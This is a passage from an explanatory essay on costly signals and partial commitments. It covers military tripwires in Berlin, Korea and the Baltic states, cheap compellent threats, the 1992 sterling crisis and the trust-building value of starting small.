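Other survey evidence supports Schelling more. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to drive out an invader and then backed down. They disapproved more strongly if 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. This disapproval is closer to a tied-hands cost than general support for a war is, because a president may fight to avoid looking weak even when most voters would prefer peace.

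Surveys of Americans also can't show what an enemy believes. An attacker who overestimates the public's anger will hold back even if an attack would not have provoked it. The experiments cast doubt on the claim that deaths guarantee intervention, but an attacker's unwillingness to risk intervention may be enough for deterrence.

Reiter also doubts that governments set tripwires on purpose. He finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not station small forces in Europe to bind themselves to fight. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the US government recognised that the deaths of its soldiers might draw it into an unwanted war and took steps to make such deaths less likely.

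This supports Reiter's view that governments prefer flexible commitments. But if presidents could easily ignore the deaths of soldiers, they would have had little reason to take these precautions. The precautions therefore suggest that Washington took the danger of a tripwire seriously, even though it had not sought one.

### Was anyone planning to take West Berlin?

Archives opened since Schelling wrote have also weakened his main example. They indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s intended to invade West Berlin. Soviet and East German officials discussed the loss of refugees to the West, the East German economy and the possibility of closing off access to the city, but they did not discuss an invasion, even as a contingency. In the summer of 1961, Warsaw Pact military discussions were about how the West would react when the border closed.

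The critics go a little too far when they infer from the lack of any plan to attack that the garrison deterred nothing. If the garrison had long ago convinced Soviet leaders that an invasion was out of the question, they would have had no reason to keep discussing one, and the records might look much the same. But the archives do show that peace in West Berlin is not, by itself, evidence for tripwires.

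Frederick, Watts and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, view the garrison more favourably in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (2020). They conclude that reinforcing West Berlin with a battle group in 1961, together with plans to strengthen American forces across Europe, helped change Soviet perceptions of American commitment and calm the crisis. But the battle group and the wider build-up happened together, so we cannot tell from this case what the battle group would have achieved alone.

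### Winning before help arrives

Korea offers a comparison between a large force and a very small one. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there were as many as 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused, partly because the Americans would interfere.

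The United States then withdrew most of its soldiers. In September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 were left, and American officials privately described the remaining presence as a "trip-wire". In April 1950, Kim promised Stalin that the war would be over within days. Stalin approved the invasion and told Kim that the Americans must not have time to come to their senses. North Korea invaded in June.

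Reiter and other critics conclude that the larger force helped to deter an invasion in 1949 and that the tripwire failed in 1950. In the earlier table, Stalin expected a quick victory to put him in the right-hand column. Kim had also told him that South Koreans would rise up in support of the invasion, which would have made it even harder for American forces to return.

These records bear on Schelling's suspicion that Acheson's speech encouraged the attack. In private, Soviet and Chinese officials treated the speech as a deception, and one called it a "smokescreen". Stalin still worried about American intervention after he learned of the speech, so the small American presence probably did not convince him that Washington lacked resolve. He seems to have expected the war to end before that resolve could make a difference.

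The comparison has weaknesses, one of which is that much else changed between the two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the communists won the Chinese civil war that autumn. The Americans who stayed in South Korea were mainly military advisers, so a supporter of tripwires could fairly object that Washington never placed one there. Stalin and Kim had also just seen thousands of soldiers leave, and they may have given that more weight than the few hundred who remained.

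Stalin misjudged the Americans. The United States committed forces within a week of the invasion, before it had lost many soldiers, so it didn't need a tripwire to make it intervene. The invasion went ahead because the enemies of the United States had not expected it to arrive in time.

The critics' other main case is Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops when the war began. Germany planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, then turn on Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, assumed that Britain would enter the war but that its army would arrive too late. A British battalion in Belgium would therefore only have confirmed his belief that Britain would fight.

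A larger British force might have upset the German timetable. German planners had worried that the presence of the British army would make the march through Belgium very difficult. In 1913 the Belgian chief of staff estimated that defending the fortress city of Liège would take 60,000 men, but only 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked. The city's defences fell only two days later than the Germans had planned.

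This case is a thought experiment, because Britain never sent the troops. Belgium was neutral and would have found it hard to accept them. The argument also relies on the views of German generals, but the chancellor cared more about British neutrality and tried to secure it in late July. A clear British commitment might have influenced him even if it did not impress the army.

### Tripwires without nuclear weapons

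Schelling's argument relied heavily on the danger of nuclear war. In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) argues that a small force can deter an ordinary invasion without that danger if two conditions hold. The attack must inflame nationalism in the country whose soldiers died, which Slack expects in any modern state. That country must also be able to send a larger force after the war begins.

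The second force can arrive after the territory falls, as long as it could then retake the territory or trap the attacker in a long war with an uncertain result. A government that can do this moves the attacker from the right-hand column of the table to the left. Slack therefore accepts much of the critics' argument about capability, but places the necessary strength outside the ally's territory.

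Slack examines Chad, Cyprus and Taiwan. French troops were in Chad from 1978 to 1980, from 1983 to 1984 and again from 1986, while Libya tried to control the country. Libya had its greatest success while the French were away. The case is useful because the same two countries faced each other under very different deployments. In Cyprus, which Turkey invaded in 1974, the tripwire failed because the defender could not send a second force. Taiwan is a test of mobile tripwires because the United States relied on ships and aircraft there in the crises of the 1950s.

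These cases give the theory some support, but Slack used them to develop it, so they are not an independent test of it. French governments chose when to enter and leave Chad, and whatever led them to leave may also have made a Libyan advance easier.

Slack also accepts that tripwires do little against aggression short of open war. An attacker can send irregular fighters, apply economic pressure or seize something the soldiers are not guarding. When East Germany closed the border and built the Berlin Wall, for example, it harmed no American soldiers, so the garrison gave Washington no reason to fight over it.

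### Where the troops are and what they can do

In the draft paper *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) use records of American deployments since the Second World War to look for the effect of troops. They think a deployment deters mainly because its cost shows how much the United States values an ally, and less because it forces Washington to fight. Money that pays for soldiers in one country cannot pay for soldiers in another, so an enemy can infer an ally's importance from that ally's share of the spending.

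Their main measure is the growth in spending on American troops in an ally's territory minus the growth in overall spending. If spending on those troops grows by 2 per cent and overall spending by 6, the ally scores −4. For each year, they also calculate the proportion of each ally's rivals that started a militarised dispute, which can be a threat or a show of force as well as a war.

As the score for troops on an ally's soil rose from −100 to 1,200, the predicted proportion of rivals starting a dispute fell from 25 to 9 per cent. But as a similar score for troops stationed nearby rose from −65 to 175, the predicted proportion increased from 13 to 65 per cent. Gartzke and Kagotani suggest that nearby troops leave everyone unsure whether the United States would use them, which tempts rivals to probe.

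The results support keeping troops on an ally's territory, but they provide little evidence on whether a small garrison is enough, because the measure tracks growth rather than size. If overall spending stayed flat, an ally whose garrison grew from 100 to 500 soldiers would score about 400, while one that had hosted 30,000 soldiers for decades would score close to zero.

Frederick and colleagues used similar kinds of data and found almost the reverse. They found the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, particularly when these were near the ally rather than on the front line. They found little or no such evidence for air and naval forces. Light ground forces inside an ally's borders were associated with more militarised disputes, though not with more wars.

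That last result seems to count against tripwires, which often consist of light troops. Frederick and colleagues suggest that such troops may provoke an enemy without being strong enough to deter it. But they warn that the finding relies heavily on Japan, so it may not apply elsewhere.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A country that keeps a large armoured force for many years counts as strongly defended in the RAND analysis, but scores poorly on Gartzke and Kagotani's measure unless its share keeps growing. Neither study compares a battalion with a division in the same place, which would be the most useful comparison for judging a partial commitment.

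Frederick and colleagues also studied about two dozen crises in which the United States rushed forces to the region. Roughly two thirds of all crises led to major clashes or war, but only a little more than a quarter of those with an American deployment did after the forces were sent. None escalated after the United States sent ground forces. But countries that received this help were no more likely to achieve their aims in the crisis. The deployments seem to have preserved the existing situation without winning concessions.

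Ground forces may also have had an easy task. They take a long time to move, so the United States usually sent them where it already had bases and supplies. Those earlier commitments may explain some of the success.

### What makes an ally feel safe

Allies may want a different kind of deployment from the one that deters an enemy. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg surveyed defence experts in the Baltic states and central Europe about four kinds of American military support: tripwires, forces able to fight, temporary demonstrations and forces kept offshore. Mastro's *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia* reports their argument that allies feel safest with forces able to fight, such as a permanent base or a large deployment in their own country. *Rethinking Reassurance* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) points out that token deployments symbolise American resolve but barely change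 the military balance.

Mastro objects that a force's value as a tripwire depends on how much danger it is in rather than its number of soldiers. The crew of one ship in disputed waters might be a better tripwire than a large base far from the likely fighting. She adds that a deployment's strength depends on the enemy it faces, and that temporary operations in Asia can be quite dangerous, so they may show more resolve than they would in Europe.

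An Estonian official could be certain that America would fight and still prefer soldiers who could prevent an occupation to soldiers who would ensure that it eventually ended. The experts' preference therefore does not mean that they saw a small force as a sign of weak resolve.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Governments tend to send troops where they expect trouble, which can make even an effective deployment look harmful. Suppose a great power has 100 allies. Twenty are in danger and have a 50 per cent chance of a dispute each year, while the other 80 have a 5 per cent chance. Stationing troops in a country halves its risk. If the great power puts troops in 16 of the endangered countries and 8 of the safe ones, those 24 allies will average 4.2 disputes a year, a rate of 17.5 per cent. The other 76 will average 5.6, a rate of about 7.4 per cent. An observer who compared only these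 two rates would conclude that troops more than double the risk.

Researchers can adjust for this if they know how much danger each ally was in. Frederick and colleagues include models of where the United States chooses to station troops, and Gartzke and Kagotani report no sign that deterrence failures led to larger deployments. But governments often act on secret intelligence or private fears, which no dataset records.

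The historical comparisons also do not show whether larger forces succeed by signaling more resolve or by fighting better, because a larger force does both. The 20,000 Americans in Korea in 1949 could have slowed an invasion, and they were also a costlier signal of American commitment. Stalin's questions about numbers and his insistence on speed suggest that he was thinking mainly about fighting power. In 1994, Saddam Hussein's government took American ground troops in the Gulf especially seriously because it thought that they, unlike air strikes, could overthrow it.

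One way to separate the two effects would be to compare forces of equal strength that face different risks, such as a battalion on the border and an identical one in a distant port. If the battalion on the border deterred better, that would support Schelling. Comparing equally exposed forces of different strengths would show how much fighting power adds to deterrence, but there are few historical cases that allow either comparison.

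The evidence against tripwires therefore mostly shows that they are too weak to stop a determined attacker, and that voters may not demand a war to avenge the troops. It does not confirm Vagts's warning that sending a small force makes a government look less resolved than sending none. Even in Korea, where the tripwire clearly failed to deter, Stalin continued to fear that the Americans would intervene.

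### NATO's battle groups in the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are small, border Russia or its ally Belarus, and are far from their partners' main forces. In 2016, NATO agreed to place a multinational battle group of about 1,200 soldiers in each of them and in Poland. An attack would kill soldiers from several countries, which gives several governments a reason to respond. But a RAND war game published that year found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in about 60 hours, probably before large reinforcements could arrive.

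After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO agreed to enlarge the battle groups to brigades where necessary. Germany set up an armoured brigade in Lithuania in 2025 and planned to have about 5,000 soldiers and civilians there by the end of 2027. Canada has led a multinational brigade in Latvia since 2024. Britain keeps a battle group in Estonia and has assigned more troops, based in Britain, to reinforce it if needed.

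The plan for Estonia remains closest to the one Slack describes, with a small force in place and a larger one to follow. It is cheaper and lets Britain use the waiting troops elsewhere, but it depends on their arriving in time. Lithuania should eventually have a force that can do much more fighting before help comes. The German brigade is also a larger share of Germany's army than the same brigade would be of America's, so by Gartzke and Kagotani's reasoning it is stronger evidence of its government's priorities.

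None of these forces would necessarily deter a smaller operation. Russia could seize a border town or a stretch of forest without attacking a battle group, and allied governments would have to decide whether to fight for it when none of their soldiers had died. *Extended Deterrence Dilemmas in the Grey Zone* used survey experiments and crisis simulations to study a limited Russian incursion of this kind. Participants showed considerable reluctance to use military force to help a Baltic ally, which varied surprisingly little between audiences. A brigade can cover more ground than a battalion, so an attacker has fewer places to enter without meeting it.

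## Sacrifices that cost the sender too little or too much

As with the German brigade in Lithuania, how much a sacrifice reveals depends on the sender's means, but it also depends on what the sender would otherwise have done. Even a country with few aircraft gives up little by sending them on an air strike if its pilots would have spent the week dropping bombs on a training range anyway.

A sacrifice that the sender hardly notices doesn't show resolve, because a less committed sender could make it too. One that exhausts the sender may prove its determination but leave it less able to carry on.

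### Why weak states defy a superpower

In the two decades after the Cold War, leaders in Iraq, Haiti, Serbia, Afghanistan and Libya dismissed American military threats, although the United States was far stronger and usually carried out its threats. These were *compellent* threats, which aim to change what an opponent is already doing rather than deter a new act. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the threats failed because using limited force had come to require little sacrifice from the United States. Volunteers and private contractors do the fighting, aircraft and drones keep many of them out of danger, allies contribute troops and money, and borrowing delays paying for it.

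A weak state therefore believes that the United States will attack, but doubts that it will fight a long war if the first attack fails. Pfundstein also makes the book's argument in her doctoral thesis, *Credibility is Not Enough* (2014), which includes a formal model. In many of the model's equilibria, a superpower carries out its threat whether or not it badly wants to win, so the target learns little from seeing it do so.

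In an invented example, 30 per cent of superpowers making a certain demand would invade if the target refused, and the rest would only bomb it. Any superpower gains 2 from being seen to punish defiance. One that would not invade gains a further 1 if the target gives in. The target loses 6 by giving in and would lose 10 in an invasion.

If bombing costs the superpower 1, every superpower bombs. The target still sees a 30 per cent chance of invasion, an average loss of 3, so it holds out. If bombing costs 4, a superpower unwilling to invade would lose at least 1 by bombing, even if the target then gave way. Only superpowers that would invade are willing to bomb, so the target gives way after the first raids. If making the threat were just as costly, the target could infer that the superpower would invade before any bombs fell. Pfundstein therefore argues that for a threat to succeed without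 force, it must be costly both to make and to carry out.

The low-cost bombing in this example is a partial commitment that reveals nothing, so the target still thinks an invasion is 30 per cent likely. This is a milder problem than the one Fearon described, in which a half-hearted signal makes the sender look weaker.

### Libya and Iraq

In March 2011 the United States and its allies threatened Muammar Qaddafi with force if he did not stop attacking Libyan rebels. He carried on, as Pfundstein Chamberlain's theory predicts. In her case studies, she finds that both Qaddafi and Saddam Hussein expected the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home". Qaddafi was right that no American army would invade, but air strikes helped the rebels overthrow and kill him that year.

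Iraq in 2003 fits the theory less well. The American threat was costlier than the one Saddam had faced in 1991, yet he resisted again. Pfundstein used sources captured after the invasion to investigate why. The case suggests that a high cost is not sufficient for a threat to persuade, though it may be necessary.

### Was there ever a golden age of threats?

Pfundstein Chamberlain also collected data on American compellent threats from 1945 to 2007, and found that they became more frequent after the Cold War but succeeded less often. Todd Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, reports that the comparison rests on 19 cases. Threats succeeded in six of the eleven Cold War cases and two of the eight later ones. By his calculation, a gap that large would appear about one time in five even if the underlying success rate had not changed. With an exact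 test, which suits such small numbers better, the figure is about one time in three.

Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- **China, 1953.** Pfundstein Chamberlain credits a secret nuclear threat with bringing China to accept an armistice in Korea. Sechser finds no evidence that the threat reached Chinese officials, or that China conceded anything it had not already agreed to.
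- **Syria, 1970.** She credits an American naval deployment with ending Syria's invasion of Jordan. Sechser replies that the ships were there to deter the Soviet Union, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks.
- **North Vietnam, 1972.** She counts the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong as a success because a peace agreement followed. North Vietnam had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had to carry out its threat, which by her own definition rules out a success.

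Without these cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent. Sechser acknowledges that all three are ambiguous, but if the result depends on them, the data do not show that costlier threats worked better.

Sechser also questions the theory. If the United States sacrifices so little when it uses force, an adversary should have no reason to doubt that it will keep using it. He answers that this is true only of limited force. Occupying a country still requires a great sacrifice, and the United States avoids it if it can. President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so in Sechser's view Qaddafi understood American resolve perfectly well.

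Both accounts explain why a target would hold out against air strikes, but they differ over whether the target is making a mistake. Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that some superpowers are resolved but cannot show it, so targets will sometimes misjudge them, as Saddam did in 2003. Sechser argues that the target in Libya correctly saw that the United States was unwilling to go further. He adds that a government that works hard to protect its soldiers and voters from the costs of war may reveal how much those costs trouble it. On this view, using force in a way that limits those costs is a sign of weak resolve, which is closer to Fearon's conjecture.

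A threat can even be more credible because it is cheap to carry out. Sechser cites Amy Zegart's argument that drones are so cheap to keep flying that an opponent cannot hope to outlast them. This could work where drones alone can do enough damage to change the opponent's mind, but it would not help a government that could enforce its demand only through an occupation.

### Aircraft as a signal

*Flying to Fail* (Post 2019) tested a similar idea on 210 cases of compellence by separating military demonstrations into air, naval and land signals. Threats backed by air signals were less likely to succeed than those backed by naval or land signals. Post argues that this is because sending aircraft costs less money, loses fewer lives, creates less political embarrassment if the government backs down, carries less risk of an unplanned clash, and does little to change the military balance.

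The last of these concerns fighting power rather than signalling. The result also calls for some caution because Post had found instead, in an earlier master's thesis, that air, naval and land demonstrations were equally effective and that higher sunk costs made no difference to the outcome.

Governments may also choose aircraft for disputes they care less about. If so, Post's finding would be useful to observers, who could reasonably take aircraft as a sign of low resolve. But a government could not be sure of doing better by sending soldiers instead, since its past land deployments would have succeeded partly because those disputes mattered more to it.

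### Costly signals tend to come late

A government usually tries a small sacrifice before a larger one, so it makes the larger one against opponents who have already shown that they are stubborn. Suppose a government warns 100 opponents and 60 give way. It then deploys troops against the other 40, and 12 of those give way.

| Signal | Opponents who face it | Opponents who give way | Success rate |
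|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, sent first | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Deployment, after the warning fails | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Deployment, if the government had sent it first | 100 | 72 | 72% |

The deployment succeeded with 12 opponents after the warning had failed, so the difference between the first two rows does not mean that deployments work half as well as warnings.

*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* (Glick-Unterman, 2020), a Stanford honours thesis, used more than 124,000 archival documents to list American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970. It found that, beyond a certain point, costlier signals went with a lower chance that the opponent would give in. Its case studies of the two wars with Iraq suggest that presidents sent very costly signals when compellence was already likely to fail, partly to prepare for war and to present it as a last resort.

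Two cases are not enough to show that timing explains the whole pattern. Large threats may also backfire because a leader who yields to one loses honour and reputation. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) develop this explanation for why threats often seem to stiffen resistance, but they also consider whether some other factor produced both.

The same problem affects the comparison of American threats before and after the Cold War. Sechser lists several scholars who think powerful states fail because they demand too much, such as regime change. If American demands grew as force became cheaper for the United States to use, the success rate of its threats could have fallen even if the cost of force had no effect.

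### Who starts a crisis

Opponents also select themselves. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, modelled a crisis in which a challenger threatens a smaller state and a defender may mobilise in response. The challenger then presses on or backs off, and if it presses on, the defender fights or gives way. Leaders who back down after a show of force suffer politically at home.

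A challenger that expects the defender to fight will not start a crisis unless it is very determined. Suppose ten states want a neighbour's land. Eight would back off if a defender mobilised, and two would attack regardless. If the neighbour has a well-known alliance with the defender, the eight never make a threat, and mobilisation fails in the two crises that occur. If there is no alliance, all ten make threats and mobilisation turns back eight of them. Mobilisation therefore has a success rate of zero with the alliance and 80 per cent without it, even though the alliance prevents eight crises and two states attack either way.

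Fearon tested the idea on 58 crises since 1885, collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, in which a defender tried to protect another state. After controlling for other factors, he found that the defender's threat was less likely to work if the defender was allied with the state it was protecting. Threats by major powers against minor ones worked in 18 of 20 cases, compared with about half of the others. The minor powers presumably knew they were weaker before the major power responded. Fearon thinks they were testing whether the major power cared about places such as Belize or Kuwait, and withdrew when they found that it did.

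After 1945, defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 crises, and defenders without them succeeded in 2 of 9. Few of the successes involved anything like a nuclear threat. Fearon's explanation is again that challengers avoided issues they knew were important to nuclear powers. In his account, the remaining crises were over issues whose importance to the defender was in doubt, so challengers learned something new from a costly response.

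In his data, the defender's threat failed in 2 of 18 crises between states with no earlier crisis, and in 18 of 40 between states with one. How the defender had behaved in that earlier crisis made no reliable difference. In Fearon's model, a state that resists for a while and then concedes has still shown more willingness to fight than one that never resisted, so whoever challenges it again is likely to be determined.

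These samples are small, and one result contradicts the theory. Defenders were more likely to fight for states they traded with heavily. This should have discouraged all but the most determined challengers, so threats on behalf of those states should have failed more often, but they did not. Still, the selection effect could in principle reverse a comparison, so the success rate of costly signals is a poor guide to what they reveal.

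### When toughness uses up the means to stay tough

A sacrifice can also be too large for the sender's own good. A government that promises not to devalue its currency may have to raise interest rates to defend it, and high rates put people out of work. Masson and Drazen (1994) pointed out in *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* that investors care about whether the government will keep its promise, which depends on its circumstances as well as its character. The usual view in the 1980s and early 1990s was that investors would see the sacrifice and conclude that the government was tough.

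In the model from *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers*, even a tough government devalues if unemployment gets too high, which the paper treats as an "escape clause". Unemployment persists, so the jobs lost in defending the currency now bring the government closer to devaluing later. Investors can therefore become more confident that the government is tough but less confident that it will keep defending the currency.

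As an invented example, suppose investors think a government is equally likely to be tough or weak. Tough governments always defend the currency when it first comes under attack. Weak ones defend it 40 per cent of the time if the defence is harsh and 60 per cent if it is mild.

| What investors have seen | Belief that the government is tough | Chance that a tough government holds next time | Chance that a weak one does | Belief that the promise will hold |
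|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack yet | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Harsh defence, no lasting unemployment | 71% | 90% | 40% | 76% |
| Harsh defence, lasting unemployment | 71% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| Mild defence, some lasting unemployment | 63% | 85% | 35% | 66% |

When unemployment lasts, the harsh defence improves the government's reputation for toughness but makes its promise less believable. The mild defence is weaker evidence of toughness but leaves the promise more believable, because the government can bear to repeat it. Treisman's state faced a similar choice when it gave up an island to save its army for a more important fight.

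Masson and Drazen tested the model on the gap between French and German interest rates and reported support for the hypothesis. Investors demand extra interest to hold a currency they expect to fall, so the gap measures their doubts.

### Sterling on 16 September 1992

Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which kept European currencies within agreed limits of one another, in October 1990. Britain set a central rate of 2.95 German marks to the pound and promised to keep the pound within 6 per cent of it. Budd, the Treasury's chief economic adviser at the time, records in *Black Wednesday* (2005) that unemployment rose from 1.7 million to 2.8 million during Britain's membership, while interest rates fell from 14 per cent to 10.

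On the evening of Tuesday 15 September, after days of pressure on other currencies, the Treasury and the Bank of England agreed to buy pounds openly the next morning and to raise interest rates if that failed. The Independent's *The Sterling Crisis* gives the order of events.

| Time on Wednesday | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.00 am | The Bank of England starts buying pounds heavily. |
| 10.30 am | The German, French and Belgian central banks join in, but the pound sinks to its floor of 2.778 marks. |
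| 11.00 am | The Bank raises interest rates from 10 to 12 per cent. |
| 2.17 pm | It announces a rise to 15 per cent, to take effect the next day. |
| 2.45 pm | Share prices rally because traders expect a devaluation, which would let interest rates fall. |
| 4.00 pm | The Bank ends its defence for the day, and the pound soon drops below its floor. |
| 7.38 pm | Norman Lamont, the chancellor, suspends Britain's membership of the ERM and cancels the second rise. |

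MoneyWeek's *16 September 1992* reports that interest rates were back at 10 per cent the following day. Naef's *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* uses the Bank of England's archives and puts the reserves sold at over $22 billion and the net loss at about $4.9 billion.

The difference between those two figures affected what investors could infer. The Bank received pounds for the foreign currency it sold, and lost money only because the pound then fell. Most of the $22 billion was therefore at risk rather than spent, and worked like a tied-hands cost. The interest-rate rises were an instalment cost, which borrowers and employers would have borne.

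The interest rate rises could work only by convincing investors that the government would keep defending the pound, because the extra interest was too small to make pounds attractive by itself. An investor who saw an even chance of a 10 per cent fall in the pound within a week expected to lose 5 per cent by holding pounds, while an extra 5 points of annual interest would have earned about 0.1 per cent in that week. According to the Shropshire Star (2022), the City did not believe that such high rates would last in a recession.

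Britain had kept its interest rate at 15 per cent before, for a year from October 1989. Inflation was then rising towards 10.9 per cent, so by the end of that year the rate was about 4 points above it. In September 1992 inflation was 3.6 per cent, so the same rate would have been about 11 points above it, and over a million more people were out of work. Investors did not expect the government to keep up at all a sacrifice it had once kept up for a year. The rally in share prices suggests that some traders even took the second rise as a sign that the government would soon give up.

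Masson and Drazen's argument predicts this, and Masson (1994), in *The Credibility of the United Kingdom's Commitment to the Erm*, found further support for it in the gap between British and German long-term interest rates. He estimated that doubts about whether the government was committed had declined steadily since 1990, while doubts about whether even a committed government could bear the unemployment had become more important.

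But Budd says that the currency markets remained confident until the last week. If unemployment had been weakening the promise for two years, confidence should have faded gradually. Naef's index of pressure on the pound, which combines the exchange rate, interest rates and the Bank's purchases, rose from 0.9 on the Friday before the crisis to 49.7 on the Wednesday. In Obstfeld's explanation of such sudden collapses, a change in what investors expect of one another can make a fairly credible exchange rate fragile. Reports on the Tuesday night that the German central bank wanted the pound devalued may have set off such a change. Unemployment could still have mattered by making the promise easier to break.

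The government had also been less tough than the argument requires. It did not match a German rate rise in December 1991, and it cut its own rate to 10 per cent the following May. Budd agrees with the journalist Philip Stephens that these decisions eventually damaged its credibility. On the morning of Wednesday 16 September, it hesitated to raise rates even though the pound had traded below its floor overnight, and Naef thinks investors saw a government unwilling to make homeowners pay more for their mortgages. On that view, the sacrifices before that day were too small, and those made that afternoon came too late to change anyone's mind.

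The franc came under attack next, but France kept its exchange rate. Naef attributes this to a less hesitant government, heavy purchases of francs and more help from Germany, so the French case does not show how much resolve alone would have helped Britain.

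## Commitments made in stages

When a sender takes a small first step, like the Bank of England's first rate rise on 16 September 1992, observers can't tell from the step alone whether more will follow or whether it is the most the sender will ever do. How they should read it depends partly on what the sender wants them to believe. In coercion, the sender wants an opponent to think it will go further unless it gets its way, so a step that looks like the sender's limit undermines the threat. In reassurance, the sender wants the other side to think it will not exploit their trust. A sincere sender has good reason to start small in this case, because it may not know whether it can trust the other side either.

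### Why partners start small

Suppose a state can cut its forces along a border if its neighbour does the same. The state gains the amount it has staked if the neighbour keeps the agreement and loses that amount if the neighbour cheats. The total at stake is 10. Half of all possible neighbours are honest. The rest are exploiters, who gain only by cheating and can cheat only once, because cheating ends the agreement. They value a gain in the next stage half as much as the same gain now.

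If the state stakes everything at once, it has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, so its average gain is 0.

If the state stakes 3.33 first and 6.67 later, an exploiter can take 3.33 immediately or wait for 6.67, which is worth only 3.33 to it today, so it gains nothing by waiting. If it cheats immediately, the state loses 3.33 and stops. If the neighbour is honest, the state gains the full 10. Its average gain is half of 10 minus half of 3.33, or about 3.33.

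| First stage | Second stage | When exploiters cheat | State's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | First stage | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | First stage | 2.5 |
| 3.33 | 6.67 | First stage | 3.33 |
| 2 | 8 | Second stage | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | Second stage | 1 |

If the second stage is more than twice as large as the first, as in the last two rows, exploiters behave well until they can take the larger prize. The state therefore learns nothing from the first stage and faces the original gamble in the second.

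Adding stages can raise the average gain. With three stages, with stakes of 1.43, 2.86 and 5.71, exploiters still cheat immediately, and the average gain rises to 4.29. But if the state values each stage's gains 10 per cent less than the previous stage's because of the delay, plans that double the stakes at each stage bring an average gain of 3.0 with two stages, 3.6 with three or four, and 3.4 with five.

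Starting small protects less against patient exploiters. If they valued gains in the next stage at 90 per cent of immediate gains instead of half, the state would have to stake at least 4.74 in the first stage to expose them, and its average gain would fall to 2.63.

In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson modelled a long-term partnership in which two partners who are unsure of each other decide together how much to stake over time. Only one equilibrium passes a strict test of whether the partners would want to rewrite their plan along the way, and in it they start small. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, describe this paper and Watson's 2002 paper on the same subject as identifying circumstances in which rising stakes play a key role in supporting cooperation.

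Andreoni and colleagues also tested whether people discover this themselves. Pairs of participants at the University of Wisconsin played two rounds of a game, with total stakes of 10. In each round, a player could either keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. In an earlier experiment, a computer had divided the stakes between the rounds, and pairs earned most when about a third was at stake in the first round. This time each player proposed a division, and the computer picked one of the two proposals.

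Pairs again earned most with 4 in the first round and 6 in the second, and players moved towards that division with experience. They also earned more from it than players had when the computer imposed it. Andreoni and colleagues suggest it may help partners to recognise that they both understand the game. The best division resembles the one in the border example partly by chance, because the example's answer depends on how impatient the exploiters are.

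Growing steps suit partners who are learning whom they can trust, but a successful relationship may need shrinking steps when the partners already know that each would cheat if it were profitable. Pitchford and Snyder (2004) studied a seller who invests in something for a particular buyer, who could take the benefit and refuse to pay. The seller can protect itself by investing gradually, but in equilibrium the increments have to shrink. The buyer pays for each increment to get those still to come. As fewer benefits remain, the buyer has less reason to keep paying, so each increment must be small enough that taking it without paying isn't worthwhile. An observer might think the seller was losing interest, when it was following the only plan that would work.

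### A first step can be too small

In the border example, the state learned nothing from a first stage of 1. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found a similar problem in reassurance between states. Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He later argued that they can do this however little they trust each other at first, if they choose the right stakes for the first step.

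Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned his model into an experiment with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. In each game, two players chose whether to cooperate or defect, saw each other's choice, and chose again. Each player was either "benign" or "hostile" and knew only their own type. In the second round, players earned the following amounts:

| | Benign player earns | Hostile player earns |
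|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | $0 | $0 |

The first round used the same amounts multiplied by a weight between 0.2 and 2. Suppose a third of players are benign, and benign players cooperate in the first round while hostile ones defect. A hostile player who pretends to be benign loses about 33 cents times the weight in the first round and gains about 22 cents in the second by betraying anyone it has fooled, so pretending is not worthwhile if the weight is above two thirds. A benign player loses only about 11 cents times the weight by cooperating in the first round and gains 22 cents if its partner then trusts it, so it will take the risk if the weight is below 2. First-round cooperation therefore identifies benign players only when the weight is between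 two thirds and 2.

The participants behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests. When the weight was 0.2, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, compared with nearly 85 per cent when it was 2. Other participants became more trusting after cooperative moves that risked more. But benign players were less willing to take large risks, so pairs of them cooperated most in the second round when the first round was medium-sized.

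The results are less encouraging about how much trust a good first step can create. When only a third of players were benign, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even with middling first steps. Kydd's model implies that initial mistrust should not matter if the stakes are right, but it mattered a great deal in the experiment. Yoder and Haynes designed the game to favour cooperation, so real governments, which have more to lose and can seldom choose the exact size of a first step, may do worse.

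### Good behavior while others are watching

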